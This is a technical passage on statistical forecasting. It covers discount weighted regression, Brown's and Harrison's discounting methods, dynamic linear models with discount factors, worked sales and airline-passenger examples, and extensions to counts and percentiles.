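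For a series of airline passenger numbers, Harrison used β₁ = 0.84 for the trend and β₂ = 0.93 for the season. The factors apply every month, so the small difference between them compounds. After a year, information about the trend keeps 0.84¹², or 12 percent, of its weight, and information about the season keeps 42 percent.

One of Ameen's complaints about DOUBTS was that seasonal effects carry over into the trend. Unlike Winters's method, DOUBTS corrects the level by a share of the raw error, without adjusting for the season. Suppose the level is 100, the trend is zero and December's seasonal factor is 1.5, so that the forecast is 150. With β₁ = 0.84, sales of 165, which are 10 percent above forecast, raise the level by 4.4. In a month with a factor of 0.5, sales 10 percent above forecast raise it by only 1.5, a third as much.

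Ameen also objected that DOUBTS produces a single figure with no measure of its uncertainty, and that it lacked a theoretical justification. McKenzie partly answered the second objection by proving that DOUBTS, Seatrend, Holt-Winters and Brown's general method all minimise the mean squared error for a particular family of random processes. No method can have a lower mean squared error than DOUBTS under those conditions, but a firm still has to find out whether its sales meet them.

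### Discounting block by block

Jamal Ameen wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick. He and Harrison turned the idea behind DOUBTS into a general method that works for any curve Brown's method can fit and for any number of discount factors. They called it discount weighted estimation, and it is now better known as discount weighted regression.

The method changes one step of Brown's recursion, the discounting of the matrix M(t). This is an information matrix, whose entries measure how much information the data provide about each coefficient. For a level alone it is the single number 1 + β + β² + …, the effective number of observations behind the estimate, which settles at 3.33 when β = 0.7. When the curve has several components, such as a trend and a season, the matrix has a block for each component and further blocks for the overlap between them. Ameen and Harrison multiplied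 each component's block by its own discount factor every period, whereas Brown multiplied the whole matrix by β.

In the notation of Brown's method, one period goes as follows.

1. Forecast the new observation as f(1)ᵀb(t−1).
2. Observe x(t) and calculate the error e(t) = x(t) − f(1)ᵀb(t−1).
3. Shift the old information to the new origin, N(t) = L⁻¹M(t−1)(L⁻¹)ᵀ. Multiply the block for component i by βᵢ and the overlap between components i and j by √(βᵢβⱼ). In matrix form the result is DN(t)D, where D is a diagonal matrix of the square roots of the factors.
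4. Add the information in the new observation, M(t) = DN(t)D + f(0)f(0)ᵀ.
5. Calculate the gain, h(t) = M(t)⁻¹f(0).
6. Update the coefficients, b(t) = Lᵀb(t−1) + h(t)e(t).

If all the factors equal β, then D is √β times the identity matrix and DN(t)D is βN(t). Step 4 becomes Brown's recursion for M(t), and the other steps are already the same as his. Brown's method is therefore exactly the special case of equal factors, for a record of any length, provided both methods start from the same values.

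With unequal factors, the estimates no longer minimise a single sum of squared errors in which each observation has one weight, because an old observation now counts for more in one component than in another. Each update still solves a smaller least squares problem, in which the new coefficients minimise the squared error of the latest observation plus a penalty for moving away from the old ones. The discounted information matrix sets the size of the penalty, and the square roots in the overlap keep it from becoming negative. Ameen gave the method a firmer foundation by proving that a Bayesian model produces the same forecasts.

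A computer does not have to invert M(t) every period either. If R(t) is the inverse of the discounted matrix DN(t)D, the gain is

h(t) = R(t)f(0) / [1 + f(0)ᵀR(t)f(0)]

and the denominator is an ordinary number. The program can store the inverse and update it directly.

### One winter's sales

The simplest seasonal example has two periods a year. The curve is a level plus a seasonal swing that raises sales in summer and lowers them by the same amount in winter, so its fitting functions are 1 and (−1)^k. The discount factor per half-year is 0.7 for the level and 0.9 for the season. After a long record, the effective number of observations is 3.33 for the level and 10 for the season, and the overlap between them is 0.56.

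At the end of last summer, the level was 100 and the seasonal swing was 20, so the forecast for winter is 80. Winter sales are 90, so the error is 10. Discounting reduces the information about the level from 3.33 to 2.33 and the information about the season from 10 to 9, and the new observation adds 1 to each. The gain is 0.286 for the level and 0.084 for the season. The next table compares the result with Brown's method at a common factor of 0.7.

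| | Factors 0.7 and 0.9 | Common factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the error added to the level | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| Share taken off the seasonal swing | 0.084 | 0.255 |
| New level | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| New swing | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Forecast for next summer | 122.0 | 120.0 |

Brown's method attributes the forecast error equally to the level and the season. The two corrections cancel in the forecast for summer, which stays at 120, as it would if summers and winters were unrelated series. With two discount factors, most of the error goes to the level, so a winter above its forecast raises the forecast for summer too.

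The two shares in the first column add up to 0.37, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9. In general, for polynomials and waves, once the gain has settled, the fitted value moves by a share of each new error equal to one minus the product of the discount factors. Each factor appears in the product once for every coefficient it governs. Brown's 1 − βⁿ is the case where all the factors are equal. A second factor helps with a full monthly pattern. If the level and trend have a factor of 0.9 and the season has 0.98, the fitted value moves by 35 percent of each new error, compared with 75 percent at a common factor of 0.9. Seasonal information then takes almost three years to lose half its weight, while information about the level and trend takes between six and seven months.

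### Joining components

A forecaster builds the full model by combining the components' fitting functions into one vector f(k) and placing their transition matrices along the diagonal of one matrix L. The forecast is the sum of the components' forecasts. This works because a sum of linear models is a linear model. Ameen notes that model builders use the principle in reverse, splitting a complicated series into simple parts and modelling each one.

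His general advice was to give one factor to the straight line and another to the whole season. Harrison's 1.6 percent suggests that little is lost when level and trend share a factor. The case for sharing is stronger for the sine and cosine of a wave. Each month, each turns partly into the other, so if they had different factors, the rate of forgetting would depend on the time of year.

A smooth seasonal pattern may need only one wave. Ameen cites an analysis of monthly temperatures in central England for 1964, in which one yearly wave accounted for over 96 percent of the variation and the rest looked random. That wave required two coefficients, compared with eleven for a full monthly pattern. Sales with a sharp peak in December would need more waves.

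Components need not be functions of time; a price or an advertising budget can also have its own coefficient and discount factor. *Sequential estimation of a time dependent advertising effectiveness model* used the method this way to track the changing effect of a bank's advertising. As in Brown's method with outside variables, the gain then never settles to a constant value. *Forecasting Models for Different Horizons* (2017) separates the components further by estimating the slow ones in one model and passing the results to a second model for the fast ones.

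Winters had already given level, trend and season separate smoothing constants in 1960, so separate rates of forgetting were not new. Discount weighted regression adds a gain that adjusts to the length of the record and accounts for the overlap between components. Winters's constants are the same in the first month as in the hundredth, however little the forecaster knows at the start.

### What the forecaster already knows

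The recursion needs initial coefficients b(0) and an initial information matrix M(0), which together express what the forecaster believes before any data arrive. The coefficients in b(0) are the forecaster's best guesses. To set M(0), Ameen divides the variance of each guess by the variance of the observation noise and enters the results on the diagonal of the inverse of M(0).

Suppose a firm launches a product and expects to sell 100 a month, give or take 20 (one standard deviation), and monthly sales have random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance is 400/100, or 4, so the prior guess has the weight of a quarter of an observation. With β = 0.7, the level moves by 1/(1 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 0.85, of the first month's forecast error, so first sales of 110 raise it to 108.5. If similar products have made the firm more confident, so that it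 expects 100 give or take 5, the guess has the weight of four observations and the same sales raise the level only to 102.6. The forecaster thus chooses the weight of the starting value, whereas Zehna complained that in Brown's method this weight was large and nobody had chosen it.

A forecaster with no idea of the coefficients' size can put a very large number, such as 100,000, on the diagonal of the inverse. Ameen considers this adequate, though he thinks people usually know at least the rough size and should use that knowledge. The choice stops mattering after about as many observations as there are coefficients, because the data then dominate.

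The forecaster can also apply judgment later. If a competitor closes and the forecaster expects sales to jump, the old information about the level is suddenly much less useful, but the seasonal pattern is probably intact. Ameen raises the discount factor of the affected block to the power N for one period, which ages its information by N periods at once. In the example of summer and winter sales, ageing the level by ten half-years before the winter figure arrives lowers its factor from 0.7 to 0.028. The level then moves by 90 percent of the error and the seasonal effect by 2 percent. The new level is 109.0, and the forecast for next summer rises to 128.8. The forecaster could not do this with a single discount factor without also discarding most of the seasonal pattern.

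### The airline passengers

Ameen tested the method on the monthly numbers of international airline passengers from 1951 to 1960. Harrison had found that Brown's method could not get the mean absolute error on this series below 3 percent. According to Ameen, Harrison treated 3 percent as a minimum standard and considered any method that did not meet it suspect.

Because the seasonal swings in the series grow with the traffic, Ameen worked with the logarithms of the passenger numbers, in which a swing of constant percentage has a constant size. His model was a straight line plus four waves, with one discount factor for the line and another for all the waves. He started with a deliberately vague prior, with no seasonal pattern and a 95 percent probability that the initial level was between 80,000 and 280,000 passengers a month. The actual figure for January 1951 was 145,000.

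The model forecast one month ahead throughout. Ameen measured its errors over the last six years, 1955 to 1960, and the mean absolute error was 2.3 percent. He then compared two pairs of factors, with the trend factor first in each. The pair (0.84, 0.93) came from Harrison's 1965 analysis with DOUBTS, and the pair (0.76, 0.91) reduced the error further. These are the mean absolute errors in thousands of passengers.

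| Year | Factors 0.84 and 0.93 | Factors 0.76 and 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 1956 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1957 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 1958 | 14.7 | 13.7 |
| 1959 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| 1960 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Average | 9.4 | 8.9 |

DOUBTS also averaged 9.4. The fourth forecast came from the model that Box and Jenkins had fitted to the same logarithms, and it averaged 9.3. This model starts from the change between the same two months a year earlier and corrects it for recent errors, using two constants of about 0.4 and 0.6. All four forecasts depend on two constants.

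The best and the worst of the four are only about 500 passengers a month apart, and traffic averaged 378,000 a month in those six years. Ameen found no significant difference between the methods. With the same pair of factors, the new method did exactly as well as the system ICI had been using for years.

The second pair's lead is also smaller than it seems, because Ameen chose that pair using the same errors he judged it by. Most of its advantage comes from 1958 and 1959. In 1960 it did worse than Harrison's pair, so anyone who had switched to it on the evidence up to the end of 1959 would have had worse forecasts the next year. Box and Jenkins also chose their constants with hindsight, but they minimised squared errors, which puts them at a slight disadvantage when methods are compared on absolute error. Harrison's pair, too, came from an analysis of this series, so none of the figures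 shows how the methods would have done with constants fixed in advance.

Ameen also ran the model with a grid of discount factors. The resulting errors, again mean absolute errors in thousands of passengers, show more about the need for two factors than the comparison between methods does.

| Trend factor | Season 0.8 | Season 0.9 | Season 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.71 | 9.39 | 15.36 |
| 0.7 | 9.45 | 9.08 | 15.30 |
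| 0.8 | 10.41 | 9.12 | 14.15 |
| 0.9 | 16.56 | 11.91 | 13.77 |
| 1.0 | 32.58 | 22.59 | 16.44 |

When the two factors are equal, the method is Brown's. A common factor of 0.8 gives an error of 10.41, and 0.9 gives 11.91. A common factor of 1.0, which is ordinary regression with no discounting, gives 16.44. The best pair in the grid, 0.7 for the trend and 0.9 for the season, gives 9.08. The error from the best common factor in the grid is 15 percent higher than that. The difference could be somewhat smaller, since Ameen did not try common factors below 0.8 or between 0.8 and 0.9.

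This supports Harrison's argument that the season needs slower discounting than the trend. Reversing the order, with 0.9 for the trend and 0.8 for the season, raises the error to 16.56. But the grid does not support his 3 percent threshold. On this series, a single factor gives an error of 10.41 thousand, about 2.8 percent of average traffic, at least with Ameen's model. The logarithms may explain the difference. If Harrison applied Brown's method to the raw passenger numbers, the fitted seasonal waves had to grow every year with the traffic, which required a lower factor. He may also have measured the error over different years.

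In this grid, sensible guesses at the discount factors do almost as well as the best choice, as Winters had found with his three constants. With the seasonal factor at 0.9, any trend factor from 0.6 to 0.8 gives an error within 4 percent of the best. The large errors come from a trend factor of 1.0, which leaves the trend undiscounted and forces a single growth rate on the whole decade. The seasonal waves then distort to fit what the line misses, especially when the seasonal factor is low.

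The series is also easy to forecast, and Ameen admitted that it is "not a strong test of a forecasting method". The largest errors came in 1958, when the annual growth in traffic dropped from 12 percent to 3 percent. Ameen argued that his method has an advantage at such times because a forecaster who knows of a sudden change can intervene. The comparison does not measure how much intervention would have improved the forecasts.

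Bartolomei and Sweet made a broader comparison, on 47 series, and found little difference between general exponential smoothing and Holt-Winters. Their result is less favourable to Harrison's case but does not settle it. Gardner notes that general exponential smoothing can use either one discount factor or two, but he does not report which version they used. If they used two, the result has no bearing on the disadvantage of using only one.

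## Dynamic linear models and the discount factor

Discount weighted regression reduces the weight of old data at a rate the forecaster chooses, but it doesn't explain why old data should lose value. The dynamic linear model explains this by treating the level, trend and seasonal pattern as hidden quantities that change at random over time. An old observation is worth less because the quantities it measured have since changed.

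Jeff Harrison and C. F. Stevens developed the model through many years of forecasting work with ICI. They presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in 1976 as *Bayesian Forecasting*, and the lecture notes *Time series and dynamic linear models* trace the whole Bayesian approach to forecasting back to that paper. The mathematics came from control theory. Key's *Bayesian Forecasting with State Space Models* (1985) recounts that much of that theory grew out of the American space programme, where engineers had to estimate a vehicle's position and momentum from measurements that revealed only part of them. A forecaster estimating the underlying level of sales has a similar problem.

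The model consists of two equations. The observation equation connects the data to the hidden quantities, and the evolution equation describes how the hidden quantities change:

x(t) = Fᵀθ(t) + v(t)

θ(t) = Gθ(t−1) + w(t)

The vector θ(t) contains the hidden quantities, such as the level and the trend, and F determines how they combine into an observation. The matrix G carries them forward one period. For a level and a trend, it adds the trend to the level and leaves the trend unchanged. The observation noise v(t) and the random changes w(t) are normally distributed with mean zero, and are independent of each other and over time. Their variances are V and W, and W is called the evolution variance. When θ has several parts, W is a matrix of variances and covariances.

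Apart from w(t), this is Brown's setting in different notation. F is his vector of fitting functions at the present moment, f(0), and G is the transpose of his transition matrix L. Brown kept the curve's coefficients fixed and only re-expressed them relative to each new origin, while Harrison and Stevens used w(t) to let the coefficients themselves change.

In the local level model, the simplest case, F and G are both 1. The level follows a random walk, and each observation is the level plus noise. If monthly sales have V = 100 and W = 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units and the level typically moves by a little over 2 units a month.

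### The Kalman update

At the end of period t−1, a normal distribution with mean m(t−1) and variance C(t−1) describes what the forecaster knows about the hidden quantities. In 1960, Rudolf Kalman published the rules for updating this distribution. Warnes's doctoral thesis at Durham University, *Diagnostics in time series analysis* (1994), sets them out in the form forecasters use.

1. Carry the estimate forward. Its mean becomes a(t) = Gm(t−1), and its variance becomes R(t) = GC(t−1)Gᵀ + W.
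2. Forecast the observation. The forecast is Fᵀa(t), with variance Q(t) = FᵀR(t)F + V.
3. Observe x(t), and calculate the error e(t) = x(t) − Fᵀa(t) and the gain A(t) = R(t)F/Q(t).
4. Correct the estimate. The new mean is m(t) = a(t) + A(t)e(t), and the new variance is C(t) = R(t) − A(t)A(t)ᵀQ(t).

Suppose the estimated level of sales is 100 with variance 20, and V is 100 and W is 5, as before. After a month, the variance of the level rises to 25, so the forecast is 100 with variance 125. The gain is 25/125, or 0.2. If sales turn out to be 110, the estimate rises to 102 and its variance falls back to 20.

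This is simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.2. Each month, the random change in the level adds exactly as much uncertainty as the new observation removes, so the gain stays where it is. In general, the settled gain A of a local level model satisfies

A²/(1 − A) = W/V

A smoothing constant of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a W of V/90, a constant of 0.2 to V/20 and a constant of 0.5 to V/2. Winters's advice to use a larger constant where the mean changes faster follows from this relationship.

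The variances in these steps do not depend on the observations. If sales in the example had been 160 instead of 110, the estimated level would have risen to 112, but its variance would still have been 20. A large error does not increase the variance unless the forecaster intervenes or adds a rule for such cases.

### Why W is hard to choose

The forecaster has to choose W, and its size relative to V determines how quickly the forecasts respond, as α does in simple smoothing. Warnes cites a 1985 paper by Ameen and Harrison, who considered this choice one of the main obstacles to the wider use of dynamic models because even experienced practitioners had little feel for it.

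The number of values to choose also grows quickly with the number of coefficients. A model with a level, a trend and a full monthly pattern has 13 coefficients, so W has 13 variances and 78 covariances. If one coefficient measures the effect of price, its variance depends on the units of price. Recording it in pence instead of pounds divides the coefficient by 100 and its variance by 10,000.

Past data cannot determine all of these numbers, however long the record. Ameen called this the ambiguity of W, and he and Harrison illustrated it with the model of a level and a trend. Suppose the changes in level and trend have variances W₁ and W₂ and no covariance. Replacing W₁ with W₁ + aW₂ and setting the covariance to aW₂ leaves the forecasts and their variances exactly the same once the filter has settled. This holds for every number a that keeps W a valid variance matrix, which requires a(a −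 1) to be no larger than W₁/W₂.

Each row below is such a setting, with V = 100.

| Variance of level change | Covariance | Variance of trend change | Settled gain, level | Settled gain, trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 11.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

In the first row, changes in level and trend are unrelated. In the second, a jump in the level tends to come with a steeper trend, and in the third with a flatter one. A manager might care which is true but can't tell from sales figures. Differencing the series twice removes the level and trend and leaves only the random terms. The result has a variance and autocovariances at lags one and two, and its autocovariances at longer lags are zero. That gives three numbers, while V and W together contain four.

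Warnes proved a general version for models in which F, G, V and W stay constant. In a model with p coefficients, the forecasts can determine at most p of the p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries of W. A forecaster can therefore often set all the covariances to zero and choose only the p variances. For the monthly model, this leaves 13 values to choose instead of 91.

This shortcut limits the forecasts a model can produce. Key showed that settled dynamic linear models give the same forecasts as ARIMA models, but that models without covariances cover only part of the ARIMA range, except in the simplest cases. For a level and a trend, the algebra shows that a W without covariances can reproduce Holt's method only if the trend constant γ is at most α/(2 − α), or about 0.11 when α = 0.2. Allowing a covariance within W hardly raises this limit. Single-error state-space models, in which one random term drives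 both the observation and the coefficients, avoid it.

### Replacing W with a discount factor

Ameen and Harrison stopped asking how much the hidden quantities change and asked how much information the forecaster loses in one period. If the estimate carried forward has variance GC(t−1)Gᵀ before any random change, they divide it by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

R(t) = GC(t−1)Gᵀ/δ

Subtracting the part that is already there gives the evolution variance this implies:

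W(t) = [(1 − δ)/δ] GC(t−1)Gᵀ

With δ = 0.8, the variance grows by a quarter each period, and its inverse, the information, falls by a fifth. The discount factor replaces the whole matrix with a single number that has no units, so δ stays the same if the data change from pounds to pence. Because C is proportional to V, the gain no longer depends on V, and the forecaster can calculate the point forecasts without knowing how noisy the data are.

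In the model with a level and a trend, a discount factor of 0.8 selects the second row of the table above. The data cannot distinguish between the rows, so they cannot show that this one is wrong.

In the local level model, the discount factor leads back to Brown's method. If the prior is so vague that it contains no information, the first observation sets the level by itself, with a gain of 1, and the variance of the level becomes V. Discounting raises that variance to 1.25V before the second observation, so the second gain is 1.25/2.25, or 0.556. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a constant W of 0.05V, for which the gain settles at the same value.

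| Period | Gain with δ = 0.8 | Implied W(t)/V | Gain with constant W = 0.05V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.139 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.102 | 0.291 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.058 | 0.205 |
| Settled | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.200 |

The gains in the second column equal (1 − δ)/(1 − δ^t), the weight on the latest observation when Brown's discounted least squares is applied to t observations. As t grows, the gains approach 1 − δ, and the update becomes simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.2.

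The third column implies that the level changes much more in the second period than in the tenth, though nothing about the product suggests this. Discounting makes W(t) larger early on only because the forecaster knows less then. The effect on the gains is modest and temporary in this example, but the most serious objections to discounting stem from the same feature.

### The theorem behind discount weighted regression

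Ameen's equivalence result covers any number of discount factors. Let D be the diagonal matrix of their square roots, as in discount weighted regression, and let the Bayesian model carry its variance forward by the rule

R(t) = D⁻¹GC(t−1)GᵀD⁻¹

If V is constant and both methods start from the same coefficients, with C(0) = V M(0)⁻¹, then the Bayesian mean m(t) equals the regression coefficients b(t) in every period, and C(t) = V M(t)⁻¹.

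The proof needs only one fact about the Kalman update, which is that information adds up. The inverse of C(t) is the inverse of R(t) plus FFᵀ/V. Multiplying through by V and substituting the rule for R(t) gives

M(t) = D(G⁻¹)ᵀM(t−1)G⁻¹D + FFᵀ

This is the recursion for the information matrix in discount weighted regression, with F in place of f(0) and G in place of Lᵀ. The gain R(t)F/Q(t) simplifies to C(t)F/V, which equals M(t)⁻¹F, the gain of the regression. Since the starting values, the information and the gains agree, the estimates do too. With equal discount factors, the result covers Brown's general method.

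For the Bayesian model to be a dynamic linear model in the sense of Harrison and Stevens, R(t) − GC(t−1)Gᵀ must be a valid variance matrix. It always is when there is a single discount factor, but it may not be when the factors are unequal and the errors in two components are very strongly correlated. For one level coefficient with a factor of 0.7 and one seasonal coefficient with a factor of 0.9, the limit is a correlation of 0.84. Beyond that limit the forecasts can still be computed, but no random change in the coefficients could have produced the extra variance.

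Mike West and Harrison avoided the problem in their 1989 book *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*. They gave each component its own block of W,

Wᵢ = [(1 − δᵢ)/δᵢ] × (component i's block of GC(t−1)Gᵀ)

and set the covariances between blocks to zero. This is component discounting, and it always produces a valid W. In practice the difference from discount weighted regression can be very small. In the earlier example of summer and winter sales, with factors of 0.7 for the level and 0.9 for the season, the regression gave gains of 0.286 and 0.084. Component discounting gives 0.287 and 0.086.

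### What the Bayesian form adds

The main reason to use the Bayesian version, even though the point forecasts are the same, is that it forecasts a whole distribution. With observations of 110, 104 and 120, δ = 0.8, V = 100 and a vague prior, the estimated level is 112.1 with variance 41. Discounting raises the variance to 51, and the noise in the next observation adds 100. The forecast for period 4 is therefore 112.1 with a standard deviation of 12.3, which gives a 95 percent probability that sales will be between 88 and 136. A stock controller needs this range to set a safety stock.

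Forecasters rarely know V, however, so they usually give 1/V a gamma distribution and update it with each forecast error. Each squared error, divided by the variance the error would have if V were 1, gives an estimate of V, and the method averages these estimates with the forecaster's initial estimate. In the example, the second and third observations give 16 and 105, an average of 60. Because V is estimated from only three observations, the forecast has a Student t distribution instead of a normal one, and the 95 percent range widens to between 71 and 153.

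Warnes points out that this method works just as well with an ordinary W, so it is not an argument for discounting itself. The method is convenient, but the joint distribution ties the forecaster's beliefs about the mean of the next observation to beliefs about its variance.

Missing data require no special treatment in a dynamic linear model. If a month's figure is missing, the forecaster carries out the first step of the update and skips the rest. The estimate moves forward with a larger variance, so the next observation receives a larger gain. Simple exponential smoothing has no rule for missing data, so a clerk using it has to decide whether to invent a figure or carry on as if the month had never happened.

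Intervention follows the same logic. Warnes gives the example of a bakery that opened in the summer. On the night of Saturday 17 December, the forecaster realises that customers are about to stock up for Christmas and that Monday's forecast is probably 25 to 50 percent too low. The bakery has no record of an earlier Christmas, so no method that relies on its past sales could have detected the pattern.

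Suppose the forecast is 200 loaves, the noise variance is 400 and the variance of the level before Monday's sales is 100. The owner gives a 95 percent range of 50 to 100 extra loaves, so the forecaster adds 75 to the mean of the level and about 156 to its variance. The new forecast is 275, and the gain for Monday rises from 0.2 to 0.39. If the bakery sells 300 loaves on Monday, the estimated level becomes 285. The judgment changes the forecast at once, and the larger variance lets the data correct the judgment quickly. The forecaster will have to subtract the extra loaves from the level after Christmas.

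### Several series at once

A firm that holds several related products, or a trader who holds several metals, needs to know how forecast errors move together. Triantafyllopoulos (2006), in *Multivariate Control Charts based on Bayesian State Space Models*, extends the local level model to a vector of series. The observation noise has covariance matrix Σ, and the changes in the levels have covariance Σ multiplied by a single number set by a discount factor. The method estimates Σ from the forecast errors. Triantafyllopoulos uses the model to detect changes in the behaviour of a production process or a market.

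Every series has the same gain, so each level moves by the same fraction of its own error, and the point forecasts are the same as those from smoothing each series separately with the same constant. The model adds the joint distribution. If aluminium and copper prices tend to exceed their forecasts together, the variance of a portfolio of both is larger than separate forecasts would imply. But with one discount factor, a trader cannot make the copper forecast respond faster than the aluminium forecast.

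The published formulas contain an apparent mistake that matters to anyone programming them. Write P(t) for the variance of the levels relative to Σ. The rules of the model imply

P(t) = P(t−1)/[δ + P(t−1)]

which settles at 1 − δ, as in the case of a single series. Triantafyllopoulos prints 1 instead of P(t−1) in the numerator. With δ = 0.8, a program that follows the printed version adjusts each level by 46 percent of the error instead of 20 percent.

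### The case against discounting

Discounting ties the assumed rate of change in a market to the forecaster's uncertainty, which depends partly on the length of the forecaster's record. But the length of that record doesn't affect how loyal customers are.

In the extreme case, the forecaster knows the present level exactly, so C = 0. Dividing by 0.8 still gives zero, so W(t) is also zero and the gain stays at zero for ever. The forecasts never change, whatever happens to sales. With a constant W of 5 and V of 100, the gain would start at 0.05 and climb towards 0.2. Warnes calls it paradoxical that the method breaks down when the forecaster knows most.

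For ordinary trend and seasonal models, this is a problem only at the start. Each new observation contains noise, so C settles at a positive value, which is (1 − δ)V for a local level. A forecaster can avoid the problem by starting from a positive variance. Models with outside variables are more vulnerable, because the amount of information in the data varies over time. If a firm stops advertising for a year, its weekly sales contain no information about the effect of advertising, but discounting keeps inflating the variance of that coefficient. Over 52 weeks, the variance nearly triples at δ = 0.98 and increases by a factor of about 240 at δ = 0.9.

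Forecasts several periods ahead raise a related difficulty. Ameen and Harrison described information as decaying by a factor of δ for every period ahead, leaving δ^k of the original after k periods. This doesn't match a dynamic linear model, in which each period adds variance instead of multiplying it. In a settled local level model with V = 100 and δ = 0.8, repeated discounting gives a forecast twelve months ahead a standard deviation of 19.8, whereas adding the settled W of 5 each month gives 13.4.

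West and Harrison corrected this by using the discount factor for one period only. When they forecast further ahead, or when data are missing, they calculate W from the current C and add the same W in each later period. This removes the exponential growth, but the fixed W still depends on how much the forecaster knew at the time. After a vague prior and a single observation, the fixed W is 25, and the standard deviation twelve months ahead is 22.4. The constant W of 5 would give 16.1.

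Warnes also tested the objection on a non-linear model of advertising, in which five coefficients determine how many of 66 respondents each week are aware of a campaign. The first 75 weeks were real data from West and Harrison's book. Warnes simulated the later weeks, left out five of them as missing data, and then raised the coefficient for advertising strength from 0.0224 to 0.03, as might happen with a better campaign. By then, West and Harrison's discount factor of 0.97 had made the standard deviation of the estimate too small, and the new value lay more than two standard deviations away.

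Over the last 34 weeks, the forecasts of awareness were on average 1.7 percentage points too low. Intervening by setting the discount factor to 0.1 for a single week reduced the average shortfall to 0.6 points. Using a W with variances that Warnes had chosen for each coefficient reduced it to 0.2 points without intervention.

The test shows that the problem can occur in a realistic model, but it is a weak comparison of the two approaches. It uses only one simulated series, and the winning method had separate variances for the five coefficients, while the losing one had a single discount factor for all of them. Warnes did not try a lower factor for the coefficient that was likely to change with each campaign, which would have kept that coefficient's variance larger.

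Warnes reports that choosing those variances took much careful thought, so the thesis develops a way to estimate them. For the local level model, it uses the variance of the one-period-ahead forecast errors and their covariance with the two-period-ahead errors. These two numbers are enough to solve for V and W, even if the forecaster began with the wrong values. In simulations the estimates came close to the true values, though more slowly when the initial W was too small. A model with two coefficients requires three such numbers, and Warnes did not extend the method to a full seasonal model.

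Warnes accepts that discounting is often sensible. It is easiest to defend for a model of level, trend and season with regular data, where C settles quickly and a constant W would give much the same forecasts. It is much harder to defend where observations are missing for long periods, where outside variables hardly vary, or where the forecaster already knows some coefficients very precisely.

### Counts, proportions and percentiles

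The normal distribution suits a product that sells hundreds of units a month, but not one that sells two or three, because the forecast would give some probability to negative sales. *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models* (Fernandes, 1990) develops local level models for counts, proportions and positive quantities such as waiting times. One example is the number of goals England scored in football matches against Scotland.

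For counts, the observation has a Poisson distribution, and a gamma distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/b describes the forecaster's knowledge of the Poisson mean. A new count y changes the parameters to a + y and b + 1. Between observations, the method multiplies both parameters by a discount factor. This leaves the mean of the gamma distribution unchanged but increases its variance, as discounting does in the normal model.

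Suppose a team scores 2, 0 and 3 goals, and the discount factor is 0.8. If we start with no information, a is 3 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 2 = 4.28 and b is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. The forecast is 4.28/2.44, or 1.75 goals, which is Brown's weighted average for a short record. The full distribution gives a 24 percent chance of no goals in the next match. A Poisson distribution with a known mean of 1.75 would give 17 percent, because it does not include the uncertainty about the mean. Fernandes found that forecasts in all the models were exponentially weighted averages.

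This result depends on how the model makes old knowledge less certain. Key studied another definition of a steady process and found that the familiar properties of exponential smoothing often fail for non-normal models. For instance, forecasts for different horizons may differ even though the model has no trend. Raising the gamma density to the power of 0.8 each period, instead of multiplying its parameters, leaves the peak of the distribution where it is but moves the mean. In the football example, the forecast would then be 1.86 goals for the next match and 1.98 for the one after.

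Fernandes allowed trends and seasonal patterns only if they stayed fixed over time. Dynamic generalized linear models, which West, Harrison and Helio Migon introduced in 1985, let them change. These models apply the evolution equation to a transformed mean, such as the logarithm of expected sales, and use discount factors to set W. Exact calculation is no longer possible, so the method tracks means and variances and approximates the rest.

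Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, adapted these models to the daily sales of individual supermarket items. On many days an item doesn't sell. Their method uses one model for the probability that it sells and another for the number sold if it does. On a day without sales, the second model treats the number as missing, so a run of zeros increases the uncertainty about the size of future sales without pulling the estimate towards zero.

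Sales also vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Berry and West therefore add a random effect for each day and set its variance with another discount factor, ρ. As with W, the added variance is (1 − ρ)/ρ times the variance the model already has, so ρ = 0.8 increases the variance by a quarter.

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2026), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, return to Brown's starting point and use no evolution equation. They replace his squared errors with log-likelihoods, which measure how well a chosen distribution fits each observation. They discount these as Brown did and find the parameters that maximise the sum. With a normal distribution and an unknown mean, this gives Brown's average. With counts, proportions or shares of a total, it gives equally simple recursions. They do not assume that the chosen distribution is true.

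Their second step, which is new, is to mix the discounted data with an anchor, the log-likelihood expected on average. For a series with a stable long-run mean, this pulls the forecasts towards that mean, more strongly at longer horizons. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the data have 90 percent of the weight in the mixture, Brown's average determines 88 percent of the forecast one month ahead but only 38 percent of the forecast twelve months ahead. Simple smoothing gives the same forecast at both horizons. The anchor makes sense for a series that keeps returning to its mean, but if a product's sales have permanently doubled, the forecasts would drift back towards the old level.

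Luxenberg and Boyd estimated percentiles by discounting lopsided absolute errors. De Leon, Barata and colleagues (2026) describe *exdqlm*, a software package that estimates them with a dynamic linear model instead. The hidden level, trend and season add up to the chosen percentile, and the noise has a skewed distribution with the matching share of its probability below zero, such as 95 percent for the 95th percentile.

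The package keeps the 1976 evolution equation and sets W with the formula for δ given above. Users can use a separate discount factor for each component. The simple Kalman update does not work with skewed noise, so the package either simulates from the distribution of the hidden quantities or uses a faster approximation. Users can choose the discount factors by comparing scores for the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution.

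Each percentile requires its own model, with its own estimates of level and trend. The package can then combine the results into a single forecast distribution, but nothing in the separate models keeps the 95th percentile above the 90th.

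## Mathematics and simulation: which autocorrelated series suit discounting

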